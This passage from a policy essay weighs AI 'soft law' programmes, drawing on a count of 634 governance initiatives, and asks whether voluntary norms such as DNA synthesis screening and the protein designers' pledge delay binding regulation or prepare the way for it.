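Responsible Care is one programme in one industry. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University instead counted all the AI "soft law" programmes they could find, which create expectations that a government can't directly enforce. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by Brookings, gives the total as 634, published between 2001 and 2019. Governments created more than a third of them, and about 30% publicly mentioned some means of enforcement or implementation.

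That share is lower than it should be, and it still makes the field look better than it is. *Soft law 2.0*, another account of the same database, shows that the mechanisms include internal steps such as training employees, setting a budget or making a commitment. Even the protein designers' pledge might qualify under such a broad definition. The share of programmes with an outside check is presumably well below 30%. Only 16 of the 634 programmes were classed as certification or similar voluntary schemes, while 502 were principles, recommendations or strategies.

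The count applies only loosely to biology because it ends before most of the cases here began, covers every use of AI from cars to hiring, and records what each text mentions but not whether it works. It does suggest that the pledge's lack of enforcement is normal for the AI field and not peculiar to protein designers. The gaps in participation also look similar. About 54% of the programmes in the count came from the United States, Europe or international organisations, and the fewest came from Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia.

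In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant argues that soft law works better when a third party controls something people need. Leading journals, for example, publish stem cell research only if the scientists followed agreed standards. NSTM-6 applies the same idea to grants. A journal or funder could set similar conditions for biological AI models now, without waiting for a law.

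### Whether voluntary norms delay law or prepare it

An official advisory board proposed tying federal research money to DNA screening in December 2006. The White House adopted such a rule, with verification, in November 2026, and screening was voluntary for most of the twenty years between. People who distrust soft norms can cite this as a case of delay. A voluntary programme lets officials treat a problem as dealt with, and companies have a motive to supply one. *Soft law 2.0* lists avoiding rigid legislation among the main reasons for taking part, and gives the example of video game publishers, who created their own age ratings to keep the government out. Basta, writing in the chemical trade press, mentions the argument that Responsible Care began as a way to "head off an avalanche of regulation", though he admires what it became. Barnett and King's finding helps explain how such programmes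 can delay a law, because an industry whose reputation has recovered faces less pressure for one.

The opposite view is that norms do the groundwork. After the poliovirus synthesis of 2002, private organisations took the first steps and government followed, as Epstein and colleagues recount. Marchant explains that courts can hold a company liable for ignoring principles that have become well established in its industry, and insurers can refuse to cover it. He also doubts that rejecting soft law brings hard law any sooner. Some people in early discussions of nanotechnology insisted that only legislation would do, and about 15 years later the United States still had no law specific to it. (The Charles Koch Foundation, which generally favours less regulation, paid for Arizona State's project on soft law, according to Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021). The 30% figure is hardly an advertisement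 for soft law, however.)

Neither side can prove its explanation, because nobody can observe the same twenty years without the IGSC, but each explanation fits a different part of the purchasing rule. Preparation explains the technical part well. In 2010 there was no usable list of dangerous sequences, and a mandate might have locked in the disputed "best match" method. Years of voluntary work produced the test sets and shared labels that NIST can now use.

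It explains less well why the purchasing condition came so late. By 2010 the government could have made screening a condition of its grants, as AstraZeneca already did for its suppliers. Such a condition would have been easy to evade because it would have relied on self-attestation, as the 2024 framework did, but it would still have given careful companies some advantage over careless ones for more than a decade.

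The companies' interests changed in the meantime. Mehta and Hopkins count industry support for binding rules among the main sources of political momentum, along with bipartisan security concerns and a series of biosecurity incidents. Companies that screened wanted their competitors to bear the same cost. This suggests that a norm is more likely to lead to law when it is expensive to follow and easy for rivals to ignore. A cheap norm doesn't give companies this reason to support a law, and its supporters can point to it whenever someone proposes a stricter rule.

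AI developers are somewhere in between. Safeguards cost them money and annoy legitimate users, and Anthropic has asked for compulsory testing, but the companies don't agree on what a law should require. INHR's endorsers say governments should consider mandates where competition prevents companies from adopting good practice on their own. That condition fits DNA providers and perhaps AI developers, but it fits the protein designers less well. Their pledge places very little burden on them, and there is no sign that they are campaigning for compulsory tests of their own models.
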